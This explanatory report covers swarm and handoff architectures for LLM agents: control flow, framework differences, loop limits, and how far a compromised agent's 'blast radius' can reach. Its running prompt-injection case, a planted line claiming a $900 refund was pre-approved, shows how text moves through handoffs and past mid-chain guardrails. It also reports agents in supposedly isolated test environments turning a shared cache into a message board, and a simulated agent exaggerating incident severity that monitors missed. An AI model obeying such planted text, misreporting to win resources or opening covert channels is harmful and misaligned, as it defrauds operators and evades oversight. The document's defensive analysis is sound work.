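# Swarm architectures for LLM agents: handoff without a fixed hierarchy and how far a failure can spread

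## What is a swarm of LLM agents?

In this report, a swarm is a group of AI agents that decide among themselves which of them acts next, without a supervisor to assign the work or a fixed sequence to follow. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and follow instructions. In October 2024, OpenAI released Swarm, a small experimental framework for agents that pass a conversation to one another. Critics object that one failing agent in a swarm may damage everything the others can reach.

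### Agents, tools and context

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as a language model together with the software that lets it carry out tasks on its own. The model works in a loop. In the usual version, set out in *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a thought about the situation, picks an action, receives an observation of the result, and repeats these steps until it judges that the task is complete or that it cannot continue. Most actions are calls to tools, which are ordinary programs that do things like search a database, send a message or move money. The model only produces text. The surrounding program recognizes tool requests in that text and runs them, so the agent can affect the outside world only in ways its tools allow.

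A model's context is everything it receives as input at a given step, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, and notes fetched from storage. Context has a size limit, but Zhu and colleagues point out that problems start well before it is reached. Models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long context, and software that simply cuts the oldest text can delete a rule that still applies.

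An online shop might use five agents to answer its customers. A triage agent reads each incoming message and identifies its subject. An orders agent can look up purchases and deliveries but not change anything. A refunds agent can pay money back. A records agent can read and edit customers' stored details, and an email agent can write to any customer. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and that she has moved house since ordering it. She wants a refund and written confirmation.

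Now suppose that the message carries an extra line under the signature, saying that the shop has already approved a $900 refund and that nobody needs to check the order. The developer's instructions and the customer's words both reach the model as text, so the model may follow the planted line as though the shop had written it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), a survey of security in agent systems, lists stolen data and unauthorized tool use among the results of this attack, which is called prompt injection. The shop's triage agent has no tool for paying anyone, but its output goes to an agent that does. The triage agent therefore has almost no authority, meaning what the system lets an agent do, but a great deal of influence, meaning the effect of an agent's output on what other agents do.

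### Who decides what happens next

Wibowo and Polyzos sort multi-agent systems by control flow, that is, by how the system settles which agent works when.

In a predefined workflow the developer lays down the path beforehand. Every message to the shop would travel from triage to orders to refunds to records to email, perhaps with a branch or two. Wibowo and Polyzos value the confinement this brings: an attacker who captures the orders agent gains order look-ups and nothing more. The data is another matter. It flows downstream without question, and the false approval would arrive at the refunds agent right on schedule. (Reid and colleagues do not count such pipelines as agent systems at all, since the models in them follow a plan that somebody else made.)

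In a dynamic workflow, a manager agent chooses the route while the work is going on. It would read the complaint, ask the orders agent for the delivery record, wait for the answer, then ask the refunds agent to pay. Wibowo and Polyzos call this manager, or "orchestrator" in their terms, a "Single Point of Trust", because the soundness of the whole system depends on its reasoning. If an injected line fools the manager, the manager can connect a stranger to the agent with the most power.

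In an emergent flow, no agent holds that position. The triage agent passes the conversation to the orders agent, which finds the delivery and passes the conversation to the refunds agent. The refunds agent may then turn to records if the customer has moved, or go straight to email. The agents determine the route as they go. Wibowo and Polyzos describe this kind of control flow as having an "unbounded blast radius", meaning that a compromised agent can reach and corrupt any of its peers.

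The borders between categories are less firm than the scheme suggests. AutoGen, a framework for conversations among agents, has a group-chat mode that Wibowo and Polyzos classify as an emergent flow. Zhu and colleagues classify it as orchestration, because a manager component reads the conversation and picks the next speaker. Their classification seems better, since the agents talk as peers but do not decide whose turn it is.

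### Three arrangements under one name

The term "swarm" comes from biology. Termites build a nest without a leader, each insect responding to what the others have left behind, and researchers call coordination through such traces stigmergy. Roboticists have copied this approach. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes a swarm of simple robots that switches from building to dismantling when its designers adjust two settings. People now also use the term for arrangements of LLM agents that have little in common with termite colonies or with each other.

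The shop is a handoff system, the kind that OpenAI's Swarm framework made easy to write. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces experimental multi-agent framework "Swarm"*, the framework had two building blocks. A routine was a set of instructions with the tools to carry them out, and a handoff moved the conversation to another agent. The published examples included a triage agent and customer service for an airline. OpenAI said that Swarm was not for production use, and in March 2025 replaced it with the Agents SDK, a maintained library that kept the handoff.

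Other groups coordinate through a shared board or workspace. The largest example is Agensh, a Microsoft Research system that was run with up to 1,024 workers on a single programming project (Zhan, Song and colleagues, *Agensh*, 2026). Each worker reads the goal and its peers' recent progress, posts a claim to a piece of the work, does it, checks the result, merges it into the common code and starts over. If two workers' claims overlap, they settle it by direct message. All the workers run at once, so control never passes from one to another as it does in the shop.

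This kind of coordination can also arise without anyone designing it, so a developer can end up running a swarm unintentionally. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents could write to the same store. Two of them held complementary halves of a computation. Their prompts included no instruction to collaborate and no mention that the store was shared, but agents coordinated through it anyway. The paper also describes a July 2026 episode in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments noticed one another's traces in a shared software cache and turned part of it into a message board.

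The name "swarm" is misleading for large parallel fleets of agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, sells a feature named Agent Swarm with its model Kimi K2.5. Kimi's announcement describes up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". Even if this is accurate, the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a hierarchy in which one orchestrator creates the sub-agents, splits the task and assigns the pieces. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator for this job and kept the sub-agents frozen, treating their output as observations for the orchestrator. Kimi's help page, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, summarizes the design as "commander + specialists". Zhan and colleagues put the sub-agent features of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex in the same class.

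### Fixed roles, open order

Developers of handoff systems usually set the agents' roles and possible handoffs in advance, so the common description of swarms as groups of agents without roles, which organize themselves from scratch, is mostly wrong for these systems. The developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, reproduces a typical piece of code that names a billing agent, a refund agent and a triage agent, and lists the two agents to which triage may hand over. Reid and colleagues likewise observe that builders of swarms often give the agents distinct specialties at the start, and Wibowo and Polyzos place handoffs among structures whose connections stay the same while the system runs. The order of work and the number of agents that take part are not fixed in advance.

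Experiments on agents with no assigned roles are a separate line of research. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, also separates the two, covering teams with assigned roles first and then open-ended settings, where the question is what structure emerges. *SwarmWorld* (Pal, Wang and Buehler, posted August 2026) notes in its abstract that most multi-agent systems still rely on direct conversation, predefined roles or central workflows. Its experiment used none of these. It placed hundreds of identical agents in a simulated world with building materials, where each agent saw only its own surroundings and the traces that others had left. Envisioning's glossary entry on the work, also titled *SwarmWorld* (2026), reports that the agents sorted themselves into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. Together, they produced a broader and more resilient range of technologies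 than isolated agents did, although isolated search stayed competitive for the single best artifact.

Similar specialization also appears in more ordinary settings. The workers in Agensh all receive the same prompt apart from an identification number, yet in runs with 128 workers some began to choose reviewers by past experience, and in runs with 1,024 several settled into merging other workers' code. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with identical prompts and a shared forum searched open-source software for security flaws and came to specialize in particular types of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. This difference overstates the swarm's advantage, because the swarm generated about four times as much text and roughly half its finds lay outside the directories where the separate agents were told to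 look. Within those directories, the two methods generated about the same amount of text per flaw found.

Agents' roles and the order in which they act can vary independently. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared eight ways of coordinating agents over 25,000 tasks. In the most successful one, the agents took turns in a fixed order but chose their own roles, and could sit out a task that did not suit them.

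| Arrangement | Who sets the roles | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined workflow | The developer | The developer |
| Handoff system, such as the shop | The developer | The agent now in control |
| Agensh | The workers, as they go | Each worker, for itself |
| Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm | The orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Best protocol in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* | The agents | A fixed order |

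The difference affects safety. The shop's owner knows before opening which agent can pay refunds, and can document and restrict that power. If the agents were identical, each would need the power to pay refunds, because nobody would know in advance which one would take up the work.

### Why builders choose the design

One reason to use several agents is that many tools and instructions are hard to fit into one prompt. The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued its approach suits large numbers of independent capabilities for this reason. Tool descriptions take up context, and Zhu and colleagues mention that Playwright, a program for controlling web browsers, adds 32 tools to an agent's list. Dividing the tools among several agents shortens each agent's list, but this works equally well with specialists under a supervisor, so it does not by itself favor a swarm.

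Fixed workflows are especially unsuitable when the order of work is unpredictable. If each of the shop's four specialists handles a message at most once, and at least one of them handles it, there are 64 possible routes from triage onward. A developer can collapse many of these with conditional branches, but, as Zhu and colleagues note, a workflow graph can express only the structures that its designer foresaw. A supervisor can also handle unexpected routes, so it is again an alternative to a swarm.

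The swarm's distinguishing feature is that it has no supervisor. Reid and colleagues warn that a supervisor's weaknesses, such as splitting a task badly or picking the wrong specialist, can hold back the whole system. Zhan and colleagues give the supervisor's limited capacity as their main reason for building Agensh. On the five hardest tasks of a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software from scratch, going from one worker to 128 raised the average share of passed tests from 19.31% to 28.78%. On one of those tasks, a document converter, 1,024 workers reached 55.06%, though 128 had already reached 50.94%. Testing whether the supervisor is a bottleneck would require comparing a swarm with a supervised team of equal size, but these figures only compare many workers with one.

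*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* made such a comparison, and its best protocol beat centralized coordination by 14%. That protocol fixed the order of turns, so it was not a swarm in the full sense, which complicates the lesson. Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game under three kinds of prompt: one that left them to form teams, one that prescribed the types of team, and one that made a single agent the "CEO". The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad every time. Anthropic adds that agents still struggle when they must treat one another as lasting peers with no clear hierarchy.

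None of these experiments resembles a shop with five agents, where a supervisor could easily handle the load. A swarm probably appeals there because it is convenient. To add a warranty agent, the developer writes a prompt, attaches some tools and tells the other agents that it exists, without redrawing a workflow. Zhu and colleagues recommend the design for short, well-defined chains in which each agent's output gives the next one enough information to continue. They warn that in the basic version, which keeps no lasting record between turns, an agent that has passed on control cannot see what happens afterward, and there is no coordinator to detect that the task has gone wrong.

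## How does one agent hand control to another?

One agent hands control to another by calling a transfer tool. This tool returns the second agent, whereas most tools return information such as a delivery date. The program that runs the tools then uses the second agent for the next model call. The shop's triage agent might have a transfer tool called `transfer_to_orders`.

### The loop

The documentation for the 2024 framework, OpenAI's *Swarm*, lists five steps: get a reply from the current agent's model, run any tool calls in the reply, switch agents if necessary, update stored variables, and return if the model requested no new calls. Here is the same loop in pseudocode, with the stored variables left out and a turn limit added:

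```
agent   = triage
history = [customer's message]

repeat at most max_turns times:
    reply = call_model(agent.instructions, history, agent.tools)
    add reply to history
    if reply has no tool calls:
        return reply                 # the run ends here
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(tool call)
        if result is an agent:
            agent = result           # this is the handoff
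            add "transferred to " + agent.name to history
        else:
            add result to history

stop with an error                   # turn limit reached
```

The line `agent = result` performs the handoff. At OpenAI's *Technical Success Office Hours (November 2024)*, a member of staff explained that when any function returns an agent, Swarm switches to that agent's instructions and tools, whatever the function is called and whatever else it does. In the Agents SDK, Swarm's successor, developers no longer need to write this function. The code in OpenAI's *Handoffs* shows that the library creates a transfer tool for each permitted recipient, with a short description for the model. The model uses these descriptions to choose a transfer tool as it would any other tool, and the program carries out the choice without evaluating it.

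Suppose that the customer's kettle cost $40 and that her message has no planted line in it. A run that deals only with the refund goes like this:

| Event | Agent now active | Conversation in its context | Its tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer writes | Triage | Her message | Transfers only |
| Triage calls `transfer_to_orders` | Orders | Her message, a note of the transfer | Order look-up, transfers |
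| Orders looks up the purchase | Orders | The same, plus the order record: kettle, $40, delivered Tuesday | Order look-up, transfers |
| Orders calls `transfer_to_refunds` | Refunds | The same, plus a note of the new transfer | Refund payment, transfers |
| Refunds pays $40 | Refunds | The same, plus the receipt | Refund payment, transfers |
| Refunds writes to the customer | None, the run is over | | |

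This took five model calls, two handoffs and three agents. The distinction matters later, because frameworks set their limits in different units.

Control passes completely at each transfer. The triage agent is only a set of instructions and tools, and the program stops using them once the orders agent is active. If the refunds agent later transfers back to triage, the program makes a new model call with triage's instructions and the conversation up to that point.

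A handoff passes on the conversation but not the previous agent's instructions. OpenAI notes that only the active agent's instructions are present at any time. If the developer writes a rule only into the triage agent's instructions, such as one requiring a manager to approve refunds above $100, the next agent can read everything the customer wrote but cannot see that rule.

In this basic version, an agent's authority comes from the tools its developer gave it, and a handoff doesn't change them. The refunds agent can pay because it has a payment tool, whichever agent called it. OpenAI's staff recommended dividing tools this way, so that an agent handling refunds has no order look-up tool, mainly because a model with fewer tools is less likely to call the wrong one. But a handoff can still pass the customer's text to an agent with more authority than the previous one, as the second handoff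 does here. Designs that narrow authority during a handoff need additional mechanisms.

### Handoff and delegation

Delegation needs only a small change to the loop. It replaces the transfer tool with one that runs a second loop for the other agent, from start to finish, and returns that agent's answer as an ordinary tool result. The variable `agent` never changes. The calling agent gets the answer in its own history and decides what to do next.

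If the shop had a manager agent, the manager would ask the refunds agent to pay $40. After reading the receipt, the manager would notice that the customer had also moved and ask the records agent to change her address. In the handoff version, only the refunds agent is active after the payment. If its instructions cover only refunds, it may well reply to the customer and end the run with the old address still on file.

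OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the choice between handoffs and "agents as tools" on which agent should be responsible for the final answer to the user. In a handoff, the specialist takes over that branch of the conversation, while with agents as tools, a manager keeps responsibility for the reply. Microsoft makes the same distinction and adds that the recipient of a handoff gets the conversation, while a manager can give a helper only the information it needs. Delegating through a manager therefore also gives the developer an obvious place to hold back irrelevant or suspicious text, though this depends on the manager's judgment.

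The terms "handoff" and "delegation" are not used consistently. OpenAI's reference code describes a handoff as an agent delegating a task. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "handoff" for something between the two. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, the target agent sees the full message history, and its own messages join that history when it completes. The surest test is whether the first agent gets control back automatically. By that test, the multi-agent feature that OpenAI added in beta to some of its 2026 models is delegation, since OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a model that delegates work to subagents within a single request.

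### Four current designs

The Agents SDK, LangGraph's swarm library, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Strands Agents (an open-source library from Amazon Web Services) all let the active model choose which agent runs next. They differ in what the next agent receives.

| Framework | What passes | Who may hand to whom | What ends a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The whole conversation, including tool calls and results | Each agent to those on its own list | A reply with no tool call, or the turn limit |
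| LangGraph swarm | A shared message history | Each agent to those it has a transfer tool for | A reply with no tool call |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Users' and agents' messages, without tool calls or results | .NET: declared pairs only. Python: anyone to anyone unless the developer declares pairs | By default, a reply without a transfer pauses the run for the user |
| Strands, Python | The task, a handoff message, the names of earlier agents and their shared notes | Anyone to anyone | An agent that finishes without a transfer, or one of several limits |
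| Strands, TypeScript | The handoff message and any attached data | Anyone to anyone | A response that names no next agent, with no limits by default |

OpenAI has changed its default for passing on the conversation history. According to its *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 of the Python library began to pack the earlier conversation into a single message, and version 0.7.0 made this optional again. Installing both updates would have twice changed what a team's agents read, even if no one edited a prompt. The SDK also lets a developer filter the history at each handoff and hide a handoff tool from the model until a condition is met. It limits the number of turns, meaning passes through the loop, rather than the number of handoffs. In the JavaScript version, the limit is 10 unless the developer changes it or turns it off. The original Swarm had no limit by default.

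In LangGraph, the developer creates each transfer tool for one named recipient, as LangChain's *create_handoff_tool* specifies, and gives it to the agents that may use it. The distribution of these tools therefore defines the handoff graph, the map of which agent may hand control to which. According to LangChain's *LangGraph Multi-Agent Swarm*, the system also remembers the last active agent and resumes with it when the user writes again. The function that builds the swarm has settings for the agents, the starting agent and the format of the shared data, but none for a maximum number of handoffs, so any limit has to come from elsewhere in LangGraph or from the developer's own code.

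Microsoft's design centers on the handoff graph. *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) uses the example of an online store much like the shop, in which the returns agent can escalate a case to a fraud agent that cannot transfer to any other agent. Each permitted transfer can include its own reason, such as "Suspected return fraud or abuse", which the model receives as the tool's description. In the Python version, every agent can hand over to every other if the developer declares no transfers, but the .NET version has no such default.

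Each agent broadcasts its messages and the user's to all the others, but not its tool calls or their results, so the recipient does not quite have the full context that Microsoft describes. The refunds agent would learn the kettle's price only if the orders agent had mentioned it. The broadcast also reaches agents that the sender may not hand over to. In one of Microsoft's examples, triage cannot transfer directly to refunds, yet the refunds agent still receives everything triage writes. The handoff rules, as Microsoft states, govern only who can take over next, so they do not limit which agents a sender can influence.

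The Python and TypeScript versions of Strands Agents differ more from each other in what they pass to the next agent than some competing products do. In Python, every agent can read and add to a store of shared notes, and the program gives each recipient those notes, the original request and a list of the agents that have already worked on it. In TypeScript, the recipient gets only what the previous agent chose to send. The planted line about a $900 refund would therefore reach the refunds agent word for word in Python, as part of the customer's request. In TypeScript it would arrive only if an earlier agent repeated it, but the refunds agent might then mistake it for an instruction from another agent.

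### Wrong recipients and dropped requests

A model chooses where to transfer control based on a few short descriptions, so some transfers will go to the wrong agent. OpenAI's staff warned in 2024 that a single agent choosing among more than a thousand kinds of request was unlikely to be reliable, and advised sorting requests into broad categories first. They had used this approach for T-Mobile's customer service, in a design based on Swarm's ideas. However, each added stage is another chance for error. In the shop example, the customer's full request needs four handoffs, to orders, refunds, records and email. If each has a 95% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, all four are right only 81% of the time.

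Microsoft's declared graph, which it presents as a way to prevent misrouting, blocks only transfers that the developer never allowed. A case about a broken kettle can still go to the wrong one of two permitted agents. The main remedy is to let the agent that receives the wrong case return it or send it elsewhere.

Part of a request can also be lost when the customer asks for two things, such as a refund and a change of address. The triage agent might reasonably call `transfer_to_refunds` and `transfer_to_records` in the same reply, but in Swarm only the last handoff takes effect. The records agent would get the conversation, and the refund would be handled only if that agent noticed it was still outstanding.

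### Constraints lost on the way

The orders agent may find a reason to stop the refund, for example that the shop's policy requires the courier to confirm the damage before payment and the courier has not yet done so. If it passes on a summary, the next agent might read that "the customer reports damage; courier confirmation is outstanding". This is accurate, but it omits that the refund must not be paid until the courier confirms the damage.

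Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, isolated this effect. They confirmed that the earlier agent had correctly identified an unmet requirement, kept the permissions fixed, and varied only what the next agent received. When they passed the requirement on directly as part of the task's recorded state, it survived in every case. Compressing the record, absorbing it into a plan, or leaving someone else to take responsibility for the matter repeatedly weakened the requirement. The next agent could still see the issue and even mention it, but go ahead anyway.

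The size of the problem in handoff systems is less certain. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites a test of a 32-billion-parameter model in which the loss of constraints rose from 0% with a single loop to 85% with an orchestrator and subagents. That test covered delegation and used one fairly small model. An agent that receives the raw conversation should do better than one that receives a brief, so I would not apply the 85% figure to the shop. The increase is still worrying because these experiments involved no attacker.

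Passing the full conversation avoids the need for a summary, but it lengthens the context, and models overlook material in the middle of long contexts. Either method can lose a rule, but losing it in a summary is worse. Zhu and colleagues point out that a mistake in a summary produces no warning, that later steps build on it, and that nobody can repair it once the original history is gone. With the full conversation, a later agent may still find a rule that an earlier one overlooked.

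### Loops, and the limits that stop them

Two agents can each follow their instructions correctly and still pass a conversation back and forth without resolving it. Suppose the orders agent must send all cases involving damaged goods to refunds, while the refunds agent must send any case without a damage report to orders. If neither agent can write the report, a damaged-goods case without one will keep moving between them.

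*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies repeated handoffs of this kind as one form of "infinite agentic loop". Unlike ordinary programming mistakes, these loops arise from the combination of the agents' logic, the framework's rules, what happens during the run and the conditions for stopping, so each line of code may look correct on its own. Hou and colleagues built a program that searches for paths along which an agent system can repeat costly operations without an effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 code repositories.

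Strands' example configuration has five safeguards against such runs:

- **20 handoffs.** The program stops a run that transfers control too often.
- **20 iterations.** This limit covers work by all the agents together. Each handoff starts another agent's stretch of work, so at these values the two limits nearly coincide.
- **900 seconds in all.** The whole run has 15 minutes.
- **300 seconds per agent.** One stuck agent can use a third of the total time, and three can use all of it.
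- **At least 3 different agents in the last 8 handoffs.** This check looks for a small group passing the work around among themselves.

The loop between orders and refunds fails the last check as soon as the eight-handoff window is full, well before the cap of 20. If the work also circulates through the triage agent, the window contains three different agents, so the check passes and the loop continues until another limit applies. The check can also stop useful work. A writer and a reviewer who exchange drafts four times each would produce the same handoff pattern as the two agents stuck over the damage report.

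The first four values are the defaults in Python, but the repetition check is off unless the developer turns it on. In TypeScript, none of the limits applies by default, and Strands prints a warning if the developer sets neither a step limit nor a total time limit. Even with a time limit set in TypeScript, a tool that doesn't respond to the cancellation signal can keep running past the deadline.

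Cost alone justifies a limit. The model rereads the conversation on every call, so the cost of a loop grows faster than its length. If each call adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the model reads 20,000 tokens on the 20th call and 210,000 across all 20.

### Tasks that no agent finishes

A run can also stop too early. OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a final output as text of the required type with no tool calls, which tests only the output's form. If the orders agent writes "I've passed this to our refunds team" without calling the transfer tool, the program treats that sentence as the answer and ends the run normally, and no agent sends the customer's refund.

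Microsoft's default is somewhat safer here. When an agent replies without transferring control, the workflow waits for the user, because the program has no other way to know what should happen next. The user may then notice that something is missing. An experimental autonomous mode keeps the work moving by answering in the user's place and telling the agent to continue, but this removes the only participant who knew what the customer wanted.

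Limits can themselves leave a task half done, or done but unreported. If each call uses one tool, the customer's full request takes nine model calls in the shop, one for triage and two for each of the other agents. OpenAI's JavaScript default allows 10. If the orders agent needs two extra look-ups, the program stops just before the last reply, after it has paid the refund, changed the address and sent the email. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer on OpenAI's forum described a run that hit the limit after apparently completing some work, and the developer could not retrieve the output. If the shop simply runs the request again, it could refund the customer twice. OpenAI lets developers supply a controlled reply for this case, but they still need a separate record of which actions went through.

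### What a cap cannot do

A cap on the number of handoffs reliably catches only endless loops. It may also end a run in which a misdirected case keeps moving from agent to agent. It doesn't catch a wrong recipient that answers confidently, a handoff that restates a condition as a remark, or an agent that stops before the job is done, because each can happen within one or two transfers.

The planted line is the clearest example of how poorly the number of steps predicts the damage one step can do. If the agents believe it, the $900 leaves the shop after two handoffs and four model calls, just as the legitimate $40 did. That is well below every limit in Strands' example. A cap of one handoff would stop the theft, but it would also stop every legitimate refund that starts with an order look-up.

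A check on the payment itself fits the problem better. Both Microsoft and OpenAI let a developer mark a tool so that the run pauses until a person approves the call, and OpenAI's version still works after a handoff. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, automatic input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. In the shop's full run, these would cover the triage and email agents but miss the refunds agent between them, so the developer has to attach a separate check to its payment tool.

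## What is a blast radius, and when is it unbounded?

A blast radius is everything that one failing or compromised component can damage before someone stops it. Engineers used the term for power supplies and cloud services before anyone used it for agents. It describes a worst case they can work out in advance, so "unbounded" is an odd word for a system whose developer has listed every agent and tool.

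### From power supplies to agents

In a December 2020 talk, Peter DeSantis of Amazon Web Services (AWS) explained why the company had redesigned its backup power supplies. The old ones were so large that they needed a dedicated room, and a failure there had a large blast radius. *Blast Radius* (2021) on DSHR's Blog recounts that AWS designed its own small unit and put one in every rack.

The Paper Trail's *Availability in AWS' Physalia* (2020) distinguishes an outage's recovery time, or how long it lasts, from its blast radius, or how many users or workloads it affects. Engineers usually reduce the blast radius by dividing a service into compartments. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) calls these compartments cells and compares them to the watertight sections of a ship. If 10 cells split 100 requests evenly and one cell fails, the other 90 requests go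 through as usual. This works only because the cells share no state, a condition that agents don't meet when they read one another's output.

Kang (2025), in slides from AWS, defines the blast radius as the maximum impact a failure might have. Tang (2024) works it out by taking each way a service can fail and reasoning through to the worst result.

Security engineers use the term for break-ins as well as accidental failures. Google's book on secure and reliable systems gives the example of an attacker who takes over a single program in a data center. The attacker can then impersonate that program's role across the network and read everything that any program in the same role can read. Google therefore recommends giving different services separate roles, such as one for a photo service and another for a text chat service, even if the same team runs both.

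The shop already follows this advice, yet the planted line about a $900 refund can still cause a payment. Separate roles limit what an attacker can do with a captured agent's own permissions, but not what the other agents do with its output.

### Authority, influence and committed effects

A definition of blast radius for agents must therefore cover the authority a fault can use directly, the agents it can influence, and the effects already committed by the time someone stops it.

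An agent's authority is everything the system lets it do, which is often more than its assigned task. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) gives the example of an account that can cancel any job in a software project, although the agent using it is responsible for only one release. This gap is normal because organizations change permissions slowly and assignments hourly. A worst-case figure for the blast radius has to count every job the account can cancel.

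An agent can also harm its peers by changing only its own entry in a shared queue. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and they competed for a slot that went to the more severe case. An agent could take the slot from the other by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Kanchi tested two defenses, a rule-based program and a second model that reviewed actions in advance. Both blocked every attempt to alter the other agent's incident, but neither detected the exaggeration.

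Influence is harder to count because it passes through other agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a method. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can message each other directly. Then follow the arrows from the faulty agent and collect the permitted actions of every agent along the way:

```
reach(U) = actions of U
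           + actions of every agent that a path of arrows connects to U
           (an action that several agents share counts once)
```

Parisel calls this set the agent's "effective autonomy". For the shop's triage agent, it includes the payment tool. If the planted line works, the refunds agent becomes a confused deputy, a component that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

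The full method scores each arrow and drops those below a threshold set by the company. Parisel bases the score on how far apart two agents' actions lie in the company's organization chart, adjusted for the sensitivity of the data. In his worked example, the most sensitive links between finance and engineering score about 0.22, while those between operations and the corporate division score 0.875. Confusingly, he calls the distance a "compositional blast radius", though it doesn't measure damage. For example, the distance between reading a file and overwriting it is zero. The examples below use only the reach and count every arrow.

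Committed effects depend on time. Once the refunds agent has paid $900, switching it off doesn't recover the money. Stopping the source of a failure may not prevent further damage, either. *Airlock* (2026) examines a smart-home service in which a planner supplies a schedule once, at startup, and other agents control the devices. When an alert arrives, tasks that have not yet run can still issue harmful commands, so canceling queued commands is not enough. Faster detection reduces committed effects but doesn't change authority or influence.

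### The argument that the radius is unbounded

Wibowo and Polyzos argue from the structure of swarms and give no measurement of how far faults travel. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. No central checkpoint exists where something could examine an agent's output before others use it.
2. Any agent can address any peer.
3. Peers trust what they receive, so one agent's error or malicious instruction becomes part of the next agent's context.

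From these they conclude that one compromised agent can corrupt all the others.

In a handoff system, every handoff and tool call passes through the program that runs the agents, so that program can serve as a central checkpoint. It can block a transfer that the developer has not declared, or hold a payment until a person approves it. Because it is ordinary code, it also doesn't follow instructions planted in a message. Microsoft says that "no central authority" manages the workflow in its handoff design, which is true of the agents but not of the program that runs them.

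By default, a swarm does not check the meaning of what its agents pass to one another. The program can detect that the refunds agent is trying to pay $900, but it cannot verify that the shop approved the refund unless the developer has it look up a record. The automatic checks in OpenAI's library skip the agents in the middle of a chain, so nothing examines what passes between them unless the developer adds a check.

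Some frameworks let any agent transfer to any peer by default, and others allow only the transfers that the developer sets up. Wibowo and Polyzos count handoffs among the fixed arrangements, which they credit with "confining interactions to approved paths". Their description of the unbounded case fits a conversation in which any agent can address any other better than it fits most handoff systems.

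Their conclusion also holds under a weaker premise, though. If each of the shop's five agents could hand over only to the next one around a ring, the system would allow a quarter of the transfers in a full mesh, where every agent can hand over directly to every other. A fault could still get from any agent to any other in at most four handoffs. If all the agents read one shared transcript, as in Microsoft's framework, it may spread without any handoff. Removing handoff routes therefore limits the spread only if some agents can no longer reach others, even indirectly, and only if text is shared along the same routes.

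Whether agents trust what their peers send them depends on how the models behave, which a diagram of the system cannot establish. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat trust between agents as a design fault. They argue that trouble begins when a system accepts agents' messages "as trusted reasoning by default", and that in a well-isolated system a message stays one contribution among others and does not control its recipient. Developers can try to limit this trust by labelling a peer's text as unverified, or by instructing the recipient to check each claim of approval against the order record. How well models follow such an instruction varies and has to be tested.

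The premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that, in a swarm with default settings, a fault in one agent may be able to reach all the others. How often it does depends on how the agents respond.

### Five agents with four actions each

Suppose each of the shop's five agents has four actions that no other agent has, for a total of 20. The usual sequence is triage, orders, refunds, records and email, and the fault starts in the orders agent. The supervisor in the last two rows is an extra agent that has no actions of its own and reads each agent's output before the others do.

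| Arrangement | Agents within reach | Actions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| No influence on other agents | Orders | 4 |
| One-way pipeline | Orders, refunds, records, email | 16 |
| Full mesh | All five | 20 |
| Supervisor, fault caught | Orders | 4 |
| Supervisor, fault missed | All five | 20 |

If the supervisor catches the fault 80% of the time and otherwise passes it to everyone, the expected reach is 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 7.2 actions.

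The pipeline's result depends on where the fault starts. A fault in the triage agent reaches all 20 actions, while one in the email agent reaches only four, and the average over the five positions is 12. The result also depends on the pipeline being one-way. Parisel counts any direct link between agents as two-way, because a recipient can send something back in a result or a returned file. On that assumption, the orders agent can also influence triage, so a fault in the orders agent reaches all 20 actions instead of 16.

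The worst-case blast radius is 20 with or without a supervisor. With a supervisor, that worst case occurs one time in five and the blast radius is four the rest of the time, for an average of 7.2. That average shouldn't be compared with the worst case of 20 to show how much a supervisor reduces the blast radius.

The comparison is fairer if agents in the mesh can also reject faulty messages. Suppose each agent sends its output to all the others, and each recipient independently rejects a faulty message 80% of the time. Counting messages that agents pass on, the fault's expected reach is about 9.1 actions, somewhat worse than the supervisor's 7.2. But the fault reaches all five agents only about 8% of the time, compared with 20% under the supervisor. A supervisor that is equally good at catching faults therefore lowers the average reach but makes the worst case more likely, because a single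 mistake by the supervisor exposes every agent.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because agents that run on the same model may well be fooled by the same text. If they were always fooled together, the mesh would have exactly the same results as the supervisor. If they accepted everything, the mesh's expected reach would be the full 20. The case for a supervisor therefore depends on it inspecting text better than the agents it supervises, which is plausible if checking is its main job and the others have no instructions to check anything.

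### When the supervisor is the one that fails

The figure of 7.2 also holds only if the supervisor is sound. Wibowo and Polyzos say that a supervisor that reads all the traffic is a natural place for inspection, and that developers can concentrate their safeguards there instead of spreading them over every pair of agents. But they warn that this position also makes the supervisor a single point of trust.

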